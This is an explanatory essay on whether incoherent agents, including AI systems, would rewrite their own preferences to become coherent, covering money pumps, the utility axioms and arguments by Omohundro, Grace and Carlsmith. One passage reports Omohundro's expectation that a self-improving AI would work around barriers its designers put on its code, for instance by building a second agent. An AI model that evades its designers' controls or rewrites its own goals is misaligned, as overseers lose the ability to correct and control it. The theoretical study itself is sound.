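# Would Incoherent Agents Change Their Own Preferences to Become Coherent?

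## What makes an agent's preferences incoherent, and how could it change them?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person but sometimes a company or an AI system. An agent's preferences are coherent if one can represent it as maximising the expected value of a single utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. They are incoherent if no utility function fits them, for instance because they are circular, have gaps or change over time. Incoherent agents tend to waste resources and work against themselves, so their preferences influence the future less than they could. Some writers on AI have argued that an agent able to foresee this would change its own preferences to make them more coherent. Others doubt that an incoherent agent has any reason to do so.

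### Preferences and utilities

Someone who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam for a holiday finds Cardiff more desirable or choice-worthy, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preference. Someone who is indifferent ranks the two equally. If an agent can rank every option in a finite set against every other, and the ranking contains no loops, then it can be represented by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options. So far these numbers record only the order, and 1, 2, 300 would work as well as 1, 2, 3.

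Gambles supply the distances. Suppose she ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok next and Cardiff highest, and suppose that a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is exactly as good to her as Bangkok for certain. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Bangkok then comes out at

1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The left-hand side is the ticket's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, but the ratios between the gaps stay the same. For example, if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. An agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility is an expected utility maximiser. It doesn't have to do any calculations, and utility isn't something it wants in addition to the holidays.

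John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which preferences over gambles fit this pattern. They proved that the fit exists exactly when the preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
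- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent faces the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires all four axioms. Many reject completeness because they think rationality applies only to the judgements a person makes, and she doesn't have to make one about every pair of options. As the term is used here, an agent is incoherent if it violates any of the axioms, whether or not the violation is irrational.

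### A circle, a gap and a shift

The best-known kind of incoherence is a circular preference. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a man who prefers onion to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He has no utility function over toppings, because it would have to assign onion a higher number than itself.

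He is about to get a slice of mushroom. The seller offers him pineapple instead for one cent, and he pays because he prefers pineapple. Before that slice arrives, the seller offers to swap it for onion at no charge. He prefers onion to pineapple, so he accepts. Then the seller offers to swap the onion for mushroom, again for free, and he accepts that too. He is now back to mushroom with one cent less, and the seller can repeat the offers.

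A series of trades like this is called a money pump. The agent finds each trade acceptable but ends up with what it started with and less money. The man has followed a dominated strategy, meaning a plan for which some available alternative is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences. In his case, the alternative was to keep the mushroom slice and the cent.

The pump works only if the cent matters to him. Yudkowsky uses the cent to represent anything the man could have used elsewhere, such as the time he spends swapping slices. The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also makes the lost money matter in a version with apples, pears and quinces. Its agent prefers any fruit to no fruit and can buy all three, so losing money leaves it able to buy less fruit. Neither version establishes which of the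 three preferences should change. Three toppings allow six strict orderings, and any of them would stop the losses.

Violating independence can cost an agent money in a similar way, even if its preferences among the prizes themselves don't form a circle. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million, yet would take a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The economist Maurice Allais first drew attention to this pattern in the 1950s. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires that u($1m) be greater than 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires that 0.45 × u($5m) be greater than 0.5 × u($1m). Doubling both sides makes 0.9 × u($5m) greater than u($1m), which contradicts the first requirement.

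Yudkowsky uses a switch and a coin toss to show how the conflict can lose the agent money. Setting A of the switch gives a certain $1 million and setting B gives a 90% chance of $5 million, but the agent only gets to play if the coin lands in its favour. The switch starts at A. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the agent pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands in its favour, A is again a certain $1 million, and the agent pays another cent to move the switch back. The agent would have done better to leave the switch at A, whichever way the coin landed.

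A gap is a failure of completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Someone might have no preference between these without being indifferent. A small improvement to one option can distinguish the two conditions. If she were indifferent, adding a free book for each new reader would make her prefer the first option, but if she has a gap, she may still have no preference. It is much less obvious that a gap leaves her worse off, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows that all agents who fail to maximise expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

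Preferences that shift over time are harder to classify, because an agent can have them while satisfying all four axioms at every moment. Suppose that on Monday an agent values a red ball, due for delivery on Tuesday, at ten blue balls. On Tuesday it has learned nothing new, but it values the same red ball at fifteen. On Monday it sells its claim to the ball for eleven blue balls, and on Tuesday it buys the claim back for fourteen. It ends up with the same red ball and three fewer blue balls. The axioms allow this. As the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), they concern preferences at a single time, and no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function from one day to the next. However, no single utility function over balls fits the agent's preferences on both days.

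A preference can refer to a date without being incoherent. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a creature that values Tuesday's red balls at fifteen blue balls each and all other red balls at ten. If it holds these values on Monday as well as on Tuesday, it has a single, slightly odd utility function and no conflict to resolve.

### Behaviour and what lies behind it

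All of these examples assume that one can tell what the agent prefers. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stressed that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which makes this assumption look doubtful. Grace makes the same point with a creature that only twitches on the ground. Its twitching perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to any entire history of the world in which the creature does what it actually does in each situation, and 0 to every other history.

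The man with the pizza can use the same defence. Perhaps he wanted to be offered mushroom, then pineapple, then onion, then mushroom again, and to spend a cent along the way. Nobody thinks an airline has used someone as a money pump when she pays to fly to Paris and back, though she too ends up where she began with less money.

Ngo examined how widely this defence applies, using the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole trajectories of the world, no set of choices can be incoherent, since she may value the round trip itself. Defining outcomes as snapshots of the world at an instant rules out sensible aims, such as writing a book that at least one person will read every year for a thousand years, because no single snapshot holds enough information to settle whether the author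 succeeded. It also fails to show that the traveller is incoherent, because she comes back older and with new memories, and the axioms allow her to care enormously about such differences. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real-world behaviour. He later lost confidence in his two definitions of an outcome, though not in the overall argument.

Grace grants that an onlooker can always interpret behaviour as coherent, but she replies that this does not make the agent coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. She supposes that the twitching creature, which she names Alex, has real preferences. If those preferences do not favour this elaborate series of twitches, and Alex has the self-awareness and the means to correct itself, it will do so, and its behaviour will change.

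Her other illustration is two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy sitting there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from the street, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their quarrel, while the first will probably stay put. The couples differed even while both cars were parked, but a record of where the cars had been would not have shown it.

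An agent can find and remove a conflict among its preferences only if they are something inside it that produces its behaviour and that it could alter. Some economists instead work with "revealed preference", on which an agent's preferences simply are its choices or its dispositions to choose. On that reading, its preferences have no gaps, since it always ends up choosing something, and no circles once the outcomes are described finely enough. Rewriting itself wouldn't count as a change of preference either, because what the agent does before and after the rewrite forms one history, and some utility function ranks that history highest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists understand preference as a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them.

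It is hard to say what such an inner preference consists of. Grace offers several candidates: a set of pairwise rules (given X and Y, choose X), a table that pairs situations with actions, or noisy feelings about the options with some prohibitions laid over them. It cannot be a consistent set of numbers, one for everything, because an agent with those would already be coherent. An agent whose three pairwise rules form a circle can remove the circle by reversing one of them, but an agent that runs on noisy feelings may have no particular rule to reverse. Grace suggests, as a rough test, that an internal feature counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances.

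In the discussion below Grace's essay, Ngo objected that this test ultimately relies on behaviour and so has the same problem Shah raised. He compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a game. One can prove theorems about health points within the game, and they obviously have something to do with health, but a doctor who designed an artificial liver to maximise them would go badly wrong. Shah himself accepted that the coherence arguments work for an agent that already cares about reasonably simple things, and said that he did not know how strong their effect was.

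Ngo's objection is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to forecast the behaviour of advanced AI from the axioms. It is less of a problem for the narrower question of whether incoherent agents would change their own preferences. We can assume an agent has an internal mechanism for ranking options, which it can inspect and rewrite, and then ask what it would do if it found a conflict there. The answer applies only to agents built that way, and how many real agents are is an open question.

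### Who does the changing

Grace distinguishes three ways the disadvantages of incoherence could lead to more coherent agents. An agent may reform its own preferences. The process that creates the agent may make it more coherent, through deliberate design or selection for success. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones, which doesn't require any individual agent to change.

The routes can operate separately. *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of replicators with randomly assigned reflexes, some of which turn one situation into another and eventually back into the first. If selection removes the replicators that go in circles, the population becomes more coherent even though none of its members ever considered its own reflexes. Makers can also have reason to alter an agent that has no inner conflict. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose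 AI then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be perfectly coherent, but the two of them together could have done better, and the owner has a motive to change it.

The question of whether incoherent agents would change their own preferences concerns only the first route. Self-modification here means an agent deliberately changing its own preferences or decision procedure. Brain damage may change a person's preferences, and training may change an AI system's, but neither is self-modification.

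An agent may also modify itself for reasons unrelated to coherence. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an artificial general intelligence might alter its utility function to bargain, promise and threaten more effectively, or to resist blackmail. Other agents would need to be able to observe the function at least partly, and how they chose to interact with the system would in turn influence the function. Such an agent starts out coherent and replaces one utility function with another.

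Without some special motive of that kind, an agent with a utility function generally has reason to keep it. Ngo considers the limiting case of an agent that could shape the world perfectly to its wishes. No change in those wishes could lead to anything better by its present standard, and many would lead to something worse. This reasoning does not directly apply to an incoherent agent, because it has no single standard to protect.

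Such an agent may have an incentive to become more coherent, which AI Impacts calls coherence pressure. The group adds that this pressure may often be too weak to matter, and that the agent itself can respond to it only if it can change its own preferences. Grace points out that humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently in Allais's problem. She assumes in her essay that an incoherent creature has a reason to become more coherent, although she says in a note that she is not sure it should want to by its own standards.

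## Is being exploited a reason to become coherent?

Most writers who make this argument say little about the point that troubled Grace. They show that an agent's preferences make it lose something, and they conclude that the agent will want to change them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument its usual form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he claimed that self-improving systems of almost any design will come to represent their goals as utility functions and try to act as rational economic agents.

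### Omohundro's steps

Omohundro explained the reasoning in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He starts with a system that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal and is powerful enough to change its own software and hardware. A faster algorithm would help it for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong motive to improve itself. If the designers put barriers around its code, he expects it to work around them, perhaps by building a second agent to run the modified program. Even a system without such access may have ways to change. Omohundro (2008) points out that people cannot rewrite their mental machine code but have developed cognitive behavioural therapy and hypnosis. This argument assumes that the system already has a goal for the improvements to serve, and it isn't obvious that circular preferences provide one.

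The system also has reason to be careful about changing itself, because a change that subtly altered its goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for its entire future. It can foresee that later versions of itself will make changes too, so it should make its present goals very clear to them. Those goals may start out buried in a complicated algorithm, and they may conflict. Omohundro imagines a chess-playing robot that its makers also want to play checkers. Before it acts, it has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function would record the weights. But if nothing in the robot already settles how much chess is worth relative to checkers, it has to make up the weights, which is different from clarifying goals it already has.

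Omohundro next appeals to a later version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that also covers an agent's beliefs about probabilities. He takes it to show that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. He defines exploitation as a system losing resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives round in circles, using up time and energy. As Thornley's objection implies, the theorem alone doesn't establish the claim about exploitation.

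Omohundro's last step is to explain why the system would remove more of its weaknesses than people or firms do. Markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A system examining its own design can look for every possible weakness, and it will have an incentive to remove them all if this doesn't use too many resources. At the limit it behaves as a rational economic agent, with a utility function that it will generally want to protect. The only drawback of reform that Omohundro considers is the resources it uses, as though giving up one of the conflicting preferences were no loss in itself.

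### Grace's doubt

The driver's losses have to be uncompensated "according to its own values", and in June 2021 Grace asked whether they are. The man who pays a cent to go from mushroom pizza through pineapple and onion back to mushroom thinks it bad to lose the cent. But he also thought each swap was an improvement, and he paid the cent only because he thought the first swap was worth it. Losing money for nothing is plainly bad for an agent with a utility function, but he doesn't have one. The whole series is bad according to one of his preferences, while each step is good according to one of three others. The money-pump argument relies on the first preference without explaining why he should put it above the other three.

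In Grace's own example, an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, across a wide range of holdings. Suppose it has one apple. It sells the apple for $2 and then buys an apple for $1, and considers both trades even. It now has an apple and a dollar, so it is implicitly indifferent between an apple and an apple plus a dollar. It could just as well have sold at $1 and bought back at $2, and then it would have lost a dollar through two trades it considered equally fair.

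Repeating either round trip extends the indifference to any sum of money. The indifference also extends to quantities of apples. An agent with four apples can sell them at $1 each and spend the $4 on two apples at $2 each, so it implicitly values four apples the same as two. The agent can get from any whole number of apples and dollars to any other by combining sales and purchases at the two prices, without making a trade it considers a loss.

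The agent's conflicting prices for apples also affect how it trades other goods. If the agent values a loaf of bread at $2 and has no conflicting views about bread, the loaf is still worth one apple at one of its apple prices and two at the other. Anything the agent would exchange for money, apples or bread is affected in the same way. Grace concludes that if the rest of the agent's preferences are in order, this one conflict leaves it effectively indifferent between everything. She compares this to inconsistent beliefs in logic, where any statement follows from a contradiction.

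Suppose that settling on a single price for apples would save the agent $100 over its lifetime. The agent is implicitly indifferent between having that $100 and not having it. By the same reasoning, a change that gave it a second conflict, about pears, and cost it another $100 would be no worse. The agent can therefore justify becoming less coherent as well as it can justify becoming more coherent, and its preferences, taken together, favour neither.

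Grace did not think that people are like this. Slightly incoherent people don't seem to regard everything as equally good, and she had the impression that they become more coherent over time. She wanted an explanation, ideally one that would also apply to the alien mind of an AI.

### Does the indifference really spread?

The agent never compared an apple with an apple plus a dollar. Its indifference between them is inferred from two other indifferences, and an agent that doesn't make such inferences need not have it. If offered the choice directly, it might take the extra dollar without hesitation. Insisting that it is "really" indifferent assumes that its preferences are transitive, although transitivity is one of the axioms it violates. The comparison with logic supports this reading, because a contradiction implies everything, but someone with contradictory beliefs comes to believe everything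 only if she draws the inferences.

So an agent that compares only the two options in front of it can still prefer more money to less, and that preference gives it a reason to avoid being money-pumped. In the apple case, this reason seems to be enough, because the agent is merely indifferent to each trade and can refuse it without doing worse by its own standards. But it is no longer enough if the prices change a little. An agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1 should be glad to sell an apple for $1.10. If it is also indifferent between an apple and $2, it should be glad to buy one for $1.90. It then loses 80 cents a round, even though it considers both trades improvements.

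An agent that does draw out the consequences has a different problem. If someone offers it $1.50 for its apple, one of its prices implies that the money is better, and the other implies that the apple is. It can't act on both, so something other than these preferences will decide what it does. Joe Carlsmith derives a similar conflict from circular preferences in the first of two essays on why people who reject objective moral truths should still do ethics. His example is someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery ticket gives an even chance of apples or pears, and another gives an even chance of oranges or grapes. The first ticket looks better because apples beat oranges and pears beat grapes, but the second also looks better because grapes beat apples and oranges beat pears.

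An agent with circular preferences can still choose between the options in each pair, but no agent can choose each of the two tickets over the other. This gives a reasoning agent a motive to change something, even if it doesn't care about money. However, the conflict arises only if the agent compares tickets by matching their prizes in this way. Carlsmith's imagined opponent refuses to, so it can keep its circular preferences and pick either ticket.

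Grace also wondered whether incoherence might stay within one region of an agent's preferences. It could, because the indifference spreads only among goods that the agent will exchange for one another, and only over the range where the conflicting prices apply. Suppose the agent has two prices for apples while it holds less than $10 and a single price once it holds more, and suppose it would not trade its house for any number of apples or dollars. Then the conflicting apple prices do not affect its preferences about the house.

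The doubt remains even if the agent's preferences are muddled only within one region. A money pump takes things from the agent through trades the agent accepts, so a chain of acceptable steps connects what the agent had before to whatever the pump can take. The loss therefore lies inside the muddled region, and the agent's preferences outside that region give it no reason to object to the loss.

An agent with a small, contained conflict among its preferences has reason to keep it contained, even if it has no reason to repair it. Suppose some change would make the agent willing to trade its house away in a series of small steps. Its present preferences about the house, which the conflict doesn't affect, count against that change, and no chain of trades cancels them. Becoming less coherent is then no longer as good as becoming more coherent. Whether the unaffected preferences can also be used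 to evaluate the rest depends on whether some of an agent's preferences are more basic than others.

### Giving way on noticing the conflict

The philosopher Alex Worsnip has a different explanation of why incoherence tends to correct itself. On his 2018 account, which *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) describes and criticises, attitudes are incoherent together if any agent that holds them is disposed to give up at least one "under conditions of full transparency", and if this disposition is part of what it is to have those attitudes. Full transparency means that the agent knows and consciously believes that it has all the attitudes, without self-deception or a divided mind.

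The critics illustrate this with someone whose friend has asked her to officiate at a wedding. She intends to do it, believes that she must first get ordained through the Universal Life Church, and realises that she doesn't intend to get ordained. One would expect her to change something, and she might decide to get ordained or look into whether there is another way to officiate. If she feels no pull to do either, one begins to doubt the description of her. Perhaps she only wishes she could officiate.

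Grace asked what would move the man with the pizza to abandon one of his three preferences. If Worsnip is right, her question looks slightly misconceived, because part of really having those preferences is being ready to abandon one when he sees that they run in a circle. He would need no further reason, such as saving money.

*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* objects that this gets the explanation backwards. Someone who discovers that she believes both a statement and its negation realises that one belief has to go and reasons about which, rather than just finding one of them gone. The natural explanation is that she has noticed the incoherence, so Worsnip cannot define incoherence by her disposition to respond this way without his own account becoming circular. The paper considers a reply on his behalf, that people deliberating properly consider only coherent sets of attitudes and recognise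 that they could never have reasoned their way to the incoherent set they hold. It argues that this reply is too indirect, since people revise their beliefs because they see that the beliefs can't all be true.

The critics therefore define a set of attitudes as coherent if all of them could be satisfied together in some possible world where the agent still has exactly those attitudes. A belief is satisfied when it is true, and an intention when it is carried out. In his 2021 book, Worsnip more cautiously presents the disposition as a property that all and only incoherent states share. It can then be used as a test for incoherence, and the circularity objection is less damaging to a test than to a definition.

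The critics say their definition extends to circular preferences, but showing this takes more argument than it does for beliefs. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, whereas the man's three preferences can all be satisfied as long as he only ever faces two toppings at a time. They conflict only if satisfying a preference takes more than choosing the preferred topping from a pair. Another philosopher, John Brunero, explains much incoherence by whether attitudes can all achieve their aims, but he says this explanation does not cover intransitive preferences.

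Even if everyone who notices a circle in their preferences gives up part of it, their remaining preferences may not fit a utility function. In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Fogal and Risberg say that, on the dominant view, rational requirements prohibit clashing combinations of attitudes, such as preferring strawberries to apples, apples to cherries and cherries to strawberries, but typically don't specify which attitude to drop. The man could break his circle by no longer preferring mushroom to onion, without coming to prefer onion to mushroom. That would leave a gap in his preferences. Fogal and Risberg add that, on their own view, the irrationality of a set of attitudes doesn't guarantee that there is any reason against having them.

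Worsnip's account is also limited as a way to predict what AI systems will do. Suppose a machine follows a table of pairwise rules that form a circle, and it inspects the table but doesn't change it. Worsnip could say that the machine has no preferences, strictly speaking, but it would still keep driving from Memphis to Chicago to New York. We can learn something from his account about agents whose attitudes resemble human beliefs and intentions, but we would have to find out separately whether a given system is such an agent.

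### The cost of cutting the circle

Carlsmith used to like the money-pump argument a lot and now likes it less. His main example of a circle comes from population ethics. World A is a utopia. World A+ makes everyone in the utopia a little better off and adds a vast number of lizards whose lives are barely worth living. In world Z everyone has the same life, slightly better than the lizards had. Take 100 utopians at a welfare of 100 and a million lizards at 1. The total welfare of A+ is

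100 × 100 + 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,010,000.

Putting everyone at 2 instead gives a total of 2,000,200, a higher average, and perfect equality. A+ seems better than A, and Z seems better than A+, but many people find it appalling to swap the utopia for a lizard farm.

Someone who ranks the worlds in this circle might want to break it just because she dislikes being inconsistent. Carlsmith sees something like this in Nate Soares, who has written that he is built to care about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself. Such a preference would answer Grace's question, since it would give an agent a reason to prefer more coherence to less. Carlsmith objects that it would be one preference among many. Ethicists treat consistency as a fixed constraint, but a preference for it has to compete with everything else the person cares about, and he doubts that a liking for tidy preferences should count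 for much against suffering, death and joy. A circular ranking also differs from an outright contradiction, because nobody can both buy a suit and not buy it, but she can rank the three worlds in a circle and will still do something when she has to choose among all three.

Money pumps are supposed to give a reason that even someone with no such taste will accept. Carlsmith tests this in an imagined dialogue, where his opponent says that if she sees a pump coming, she will pick one of the three options and stick to a plan for getting it. This protects her from the pumps she can foresee without changing her circular preferences. She might still lose money when options turn up unexpectedly, like a diner who chooses chocolate over vanilla, then pays to switch to vanilla on hearing that there is also strawberry. She roughly estimates her lifetime losses from this and decides that they are small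 compared with accepting the lizards.

She also questions whether paying to go in a circle is always a mistake, using a case that Carlsmith heard from the philosopher Johann Frick. A woman prefers having a moderately happy child to having none, and prefers having none to having a very happy child by paying for an expensive operation. But if she has a moderately happy child and the operation is available, she thinks she is obliged to pay for it. She pays to become pregnant, believing the operation doesn't exist. She then learns that it does and pays to sign up for it. When she discovers that she isn't pregnant yet, she pays to avoid becoming so. She ends up childless, as she began, but poorer, and it isn't clear that she was irrational at any point. One can remove the circle by counting a neglected obligation as part of the outcome, but one could excuse any choices by redescribing outcomes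 this way, as with the round trip through San Jose.

Defenders of the argument often reply that coherence is worth having even if the gain is small, because becoming coherent takes little effort and no sacrifice. The agent only has to stop paying for trades that lead back to where it started. Carlsmith argues that this does require a sacrifice. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. If it keeps A, it goes against its preference for C over A. If it trades A for C and stops, it goes against its preference for B over C. If it then trades C for B and stops, it goes against its preference for A over B. These are real preferences, and the agent may care about each of them more than about the dollar it stands to lose.

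The agent could have avoided the loss by keeping A and its dollar but, as with the pizza toppings, it can't work out from this which preference to change. Asking how strongly it cares about each preference doesn't help much either, because if those strengths could be compared on one scale, the agent would already nearly have a utility function.

Some of Carlsmith's friends treat an agent's conflicting preferences as smaller agents inside it, each with its own utility function. These smaller agents provably all do better by agreeing on a fixed rate of exchange. Carlsmith thinks this picture is often useful but assumes too much about the preferences. A preference for A over B may be no more than a tendency to take A when offered the two. That tendency isn't necessarily a goal of getting as much A as possible, and there may be nothing to offer in exchange for overriding it.

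Carlsmith's deepest objection is that the argument appeals to an incentive before the agent has well-defined incentives. The natural conclusion would be that the agent will get more utility by becoming coherent, but it has no utility function. It could become any of several coherent agents, all of which would be pleased to have the extra dollar, but it isn't any of them yet, and the dollar doesn't help it choose among them. Carlsmith doesn't think this rules out all criticism of incoherent people. For example, a man with intransitive preferences about lizards still makes a mistake if he stabs a pencil into his eye on a dare.

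Carlsmith writes in a footnote that Omohundro's prediction depends on whether coherence brings power without requiring a system to give anything up. If it does, one would expect a system that wants power to make itself coherent. The weaker the case for this, the less reason there is to expect it. Carlsmith guesses that the strongest empirical arguments for expecting coherence will concern forces outside the system, such as training and commercial pressure.

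### Reasons to look harder

In *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith (2023) gives his own reasons for examining one's values. The first is to find out which values a person can hold together. Someone might say on Monday that she prefers A+ to A, on Tuesday that she prefers Z to A+, on Wednesday that she prefers the utopia (A) to the lizards (Z), and on Thursday that she never prefers things in a circle. Each answer is easy to give, but no one can truthfully give all four. She may then criticise other people's views from a position she only imagines she holds.

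The second reason is to learn what one is actually doing. Carlsmith imagines a man eating pork who is horrified to hear of a dog kept in a crate, but feels very little when he thinks of a pig in the same conditions. The man looks for an explanation and finds that he responds to the animals his culture happens to value. Until then he didn't know what he was promoting in the world. The third reason is that he can now decide whether to go on promoting it. Carlsmith thinks this decision partly settles what the man cares about. If he stops eating the pork because of the pig's suffering, then something in him responded to that suffering, even though he felt very little.

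This gives someone with circular preferences a better reason to examine them than the loss of a few dollars, but it doesn't require her to adopt preferences that fit a utility function. She could understand her circle completely, know what it will cost her, and keep it. Carlsmith himself warns against simplifying oneself to be easier to describe. He also admits that the value of self-examination competes with that of jogging and public speaking, so the question of how much it is worth arises here too.

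As a forecast, the account applies only to agents that already want to understand and take responsibility for what they do. Carlsmith accepts that the explanation must eventually rest on a brute motivation of this sort. Many people have it to some degree, which may partly explain why Grace finds that they grow more coherent over time. An AI system might lack this motivation but still foresee that its conflicting preferences will have little influence on the future. Those preferences may then give it a separate reason to accept a change.

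## How does foreseeing little influence lead to a change of preferences?

An agent that doesn't mind being inconsistent may still mind getting little of what it wants. The influence of a preference is how much better the future goes, by that preference, because the agent holds it and acts on it. Conflicting preferences tend to have less influence than they could, and an agent that foresees this might choose to have different ones. The argument runs as follows:

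1. The agent can predict, at least roughly, how it will act.
2. It sees that its present preferences will steer the future only a little.
3. It cares how the future goes.
4. Some other set of preferences, if it held them, would steer the future more toward what it cares about.
5. It can adopt that set.
6. So it adopts that set.

### From a money pump to a forecast

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and so trades A for C and C for B, then pays to get A back. Gustafsson argues from cases like this that such preferences are irrational. But an agent can be irrational and stay that way, so predicting that it will change its preferences requires more premises than the money-pump argument does.

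The agent in the pump only has to respond to each offer as it comes, but the first premise requires it to consider the whole series. AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold before incoherence leads an agent to change itself. The first is that the agent can detect the problem, which could be hard if the problem is a logical relationship among all its preferences and it can't easily inspect them. Predicting the losses may be easier than diagnosing them. An agent that keeps accounts could notice that it ends every month with the same item and thirty units less, without knowing which preferences are responsible.

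An agent with this much foresight might refuse the trades, as Carlsmith's imagined opponent planned to do by picking one option and sticking to it. Carlsmith reads Gustafsson as objecting to such plans mainly because it is irrational to keep a commitment that goes against one's later preferences, but Carlsmith doesn't accept this. For a forecast, whether the agent will keep to its plan matters more than whether doing so is rational. If it already can, it loses little through its circular preferences and the second premise is false. If it must first change how it makes decisions, it has modified itself, though its preferences may still be circular.

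The third premise rules out agents that lose nothing by trading in a circle. *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, a post mainly about designing AI systems that people can switch off, describes a customer who doesn't care about pizza and makes the usual trades for the joy of sending the waiter back and forth to the kitchen. This customer cares about what happens during the trades, whereas a preference about future states judges a course of action by the state of the world after it ends, usually long after. According to the post, people have preferences of both kinds, and AI systems could too. The argument from foreseen influence therefore doesn't require an agent to care only about future states, but the less an agent cares about them, the less reason it has to change its preferences.

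The fifth premise concerns the agent's ability to change its own preferences. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out that any agent that is part of its environment and can act on it in many ways could in principle modify itself, for example by changing its own source code. They think more intelligent agents are more likely to learn that they can do this. However, the agent also has to know which change would give it which preferences. A surgeon who can reach every part of someone's brain still wouldn't know how to remove her liking for onion pizza.

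### Three ways to lose influence

The most obvious way for an agent with incoherent preferences to lose influence is to pay for a series of trades that leaves her exactly where she started. How much influence she loses depends on how often she is offered such trades, and Carlsmith thinks they are fairly rare in real life.

Traps may be less rare if other agents are looking for victims. *Agency and Coherence* explains that in an environment without other agents, a creature with incoherent reflexes falls into a trap only when one happens to come up, but coherent agents will seek out incoherent ones and exploit them for resources. The post is about how selection works on a population, but a single agent that expected to meet such exploiters could see this as a reason to become coherent. Losing money to an exploiter can also be worse than wasting it by going in circles alone, because the exploiter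 may spend it on something the agent opposes.

An agent can also undo its own work, without anyone to exploit it. Grace imagines a company that cycles through three chief executives who evaluate everything differently. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next week it tries to cut everything outside its central business. Even if none of the three schemes against the others, the company wastes a lot of effort adopting policies and then dropping them. It may never return to exactly where it started, so nobody could identify a money pump. For that reason, this kind of loss may be more common than the first.

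In Grace's other example, two people who want to go to different places keep taking turns driving, and they cover less distance in any direction than either would alone. To put numbers on it, suppose they are on an open plain, one wants to go north and the other east, and each drives for an hour at a time at 50 km an hour. After ten hours they are 250 km north and 250 km east of where they started. If they had driven north-east the whole time, they would have covered 500 km and ended up about 354 km north and 354 km east. Each would have gone about 100 km further in the direction they wanted.

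If one driver wants to go north and the other south, they end up where they started. No fixed heading would have been better for both, and they could both have gained only by staying put and saving the petrol. So interference between two preferences doesn't guarantee that some other arrangement would serve both better. The argument needs a separate premise, the fourth, that such an arrangement exists.

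### Comparing two futures

Let P be the agent's present set of preferences and Q another set that it could adopt. Let V(Q) be the value of the future if the agent holds Q, according to whichever of its preferences do the judging, and let c be the cost of the change on the same scale. The agent moves from P to Q when

V(Q) − c > V(P).

Q determines only how the agent will behave. The agent uses its current preferences to evaluate both sides of the comparison. Without this restriction, it could adopt preferences that are very easy to satisfy and count that as a success. Everitt and colleagues mention that highly intelligent systems might change their goals to ones that are easier to achieve. Such a change usually scores badly under the agent's current preferences, because the agent would stop working for the things it now cares about.

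If the agent has a single utility function, V is the expected value of that function. V(P) is then normally as high as V can go, so the agent keeps its goal, as Omohundro expected. An incoherent agent making the same comparison could change its preferences, because conflicting preferences can lead to a future that is worse, by the preferences used to judge it, than the future another set would have produced.

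Having little influence is therefore not in itself a reason to change a preference. Someone who wants it to be sunny tomorrow can't influence the weather, and giving up the wish won't bring the sun out. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* describes an AI system that scores each plan on two counts: whether there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, and whether humans will remain in control. A system that cared only about paperclips would make more of them. But a plan to stop caring about human control would score very poorly on the second count, so the system would reject it. It has no reason to remove its preference for human control, even though that preference reduces the influence of its preference for paperclips.

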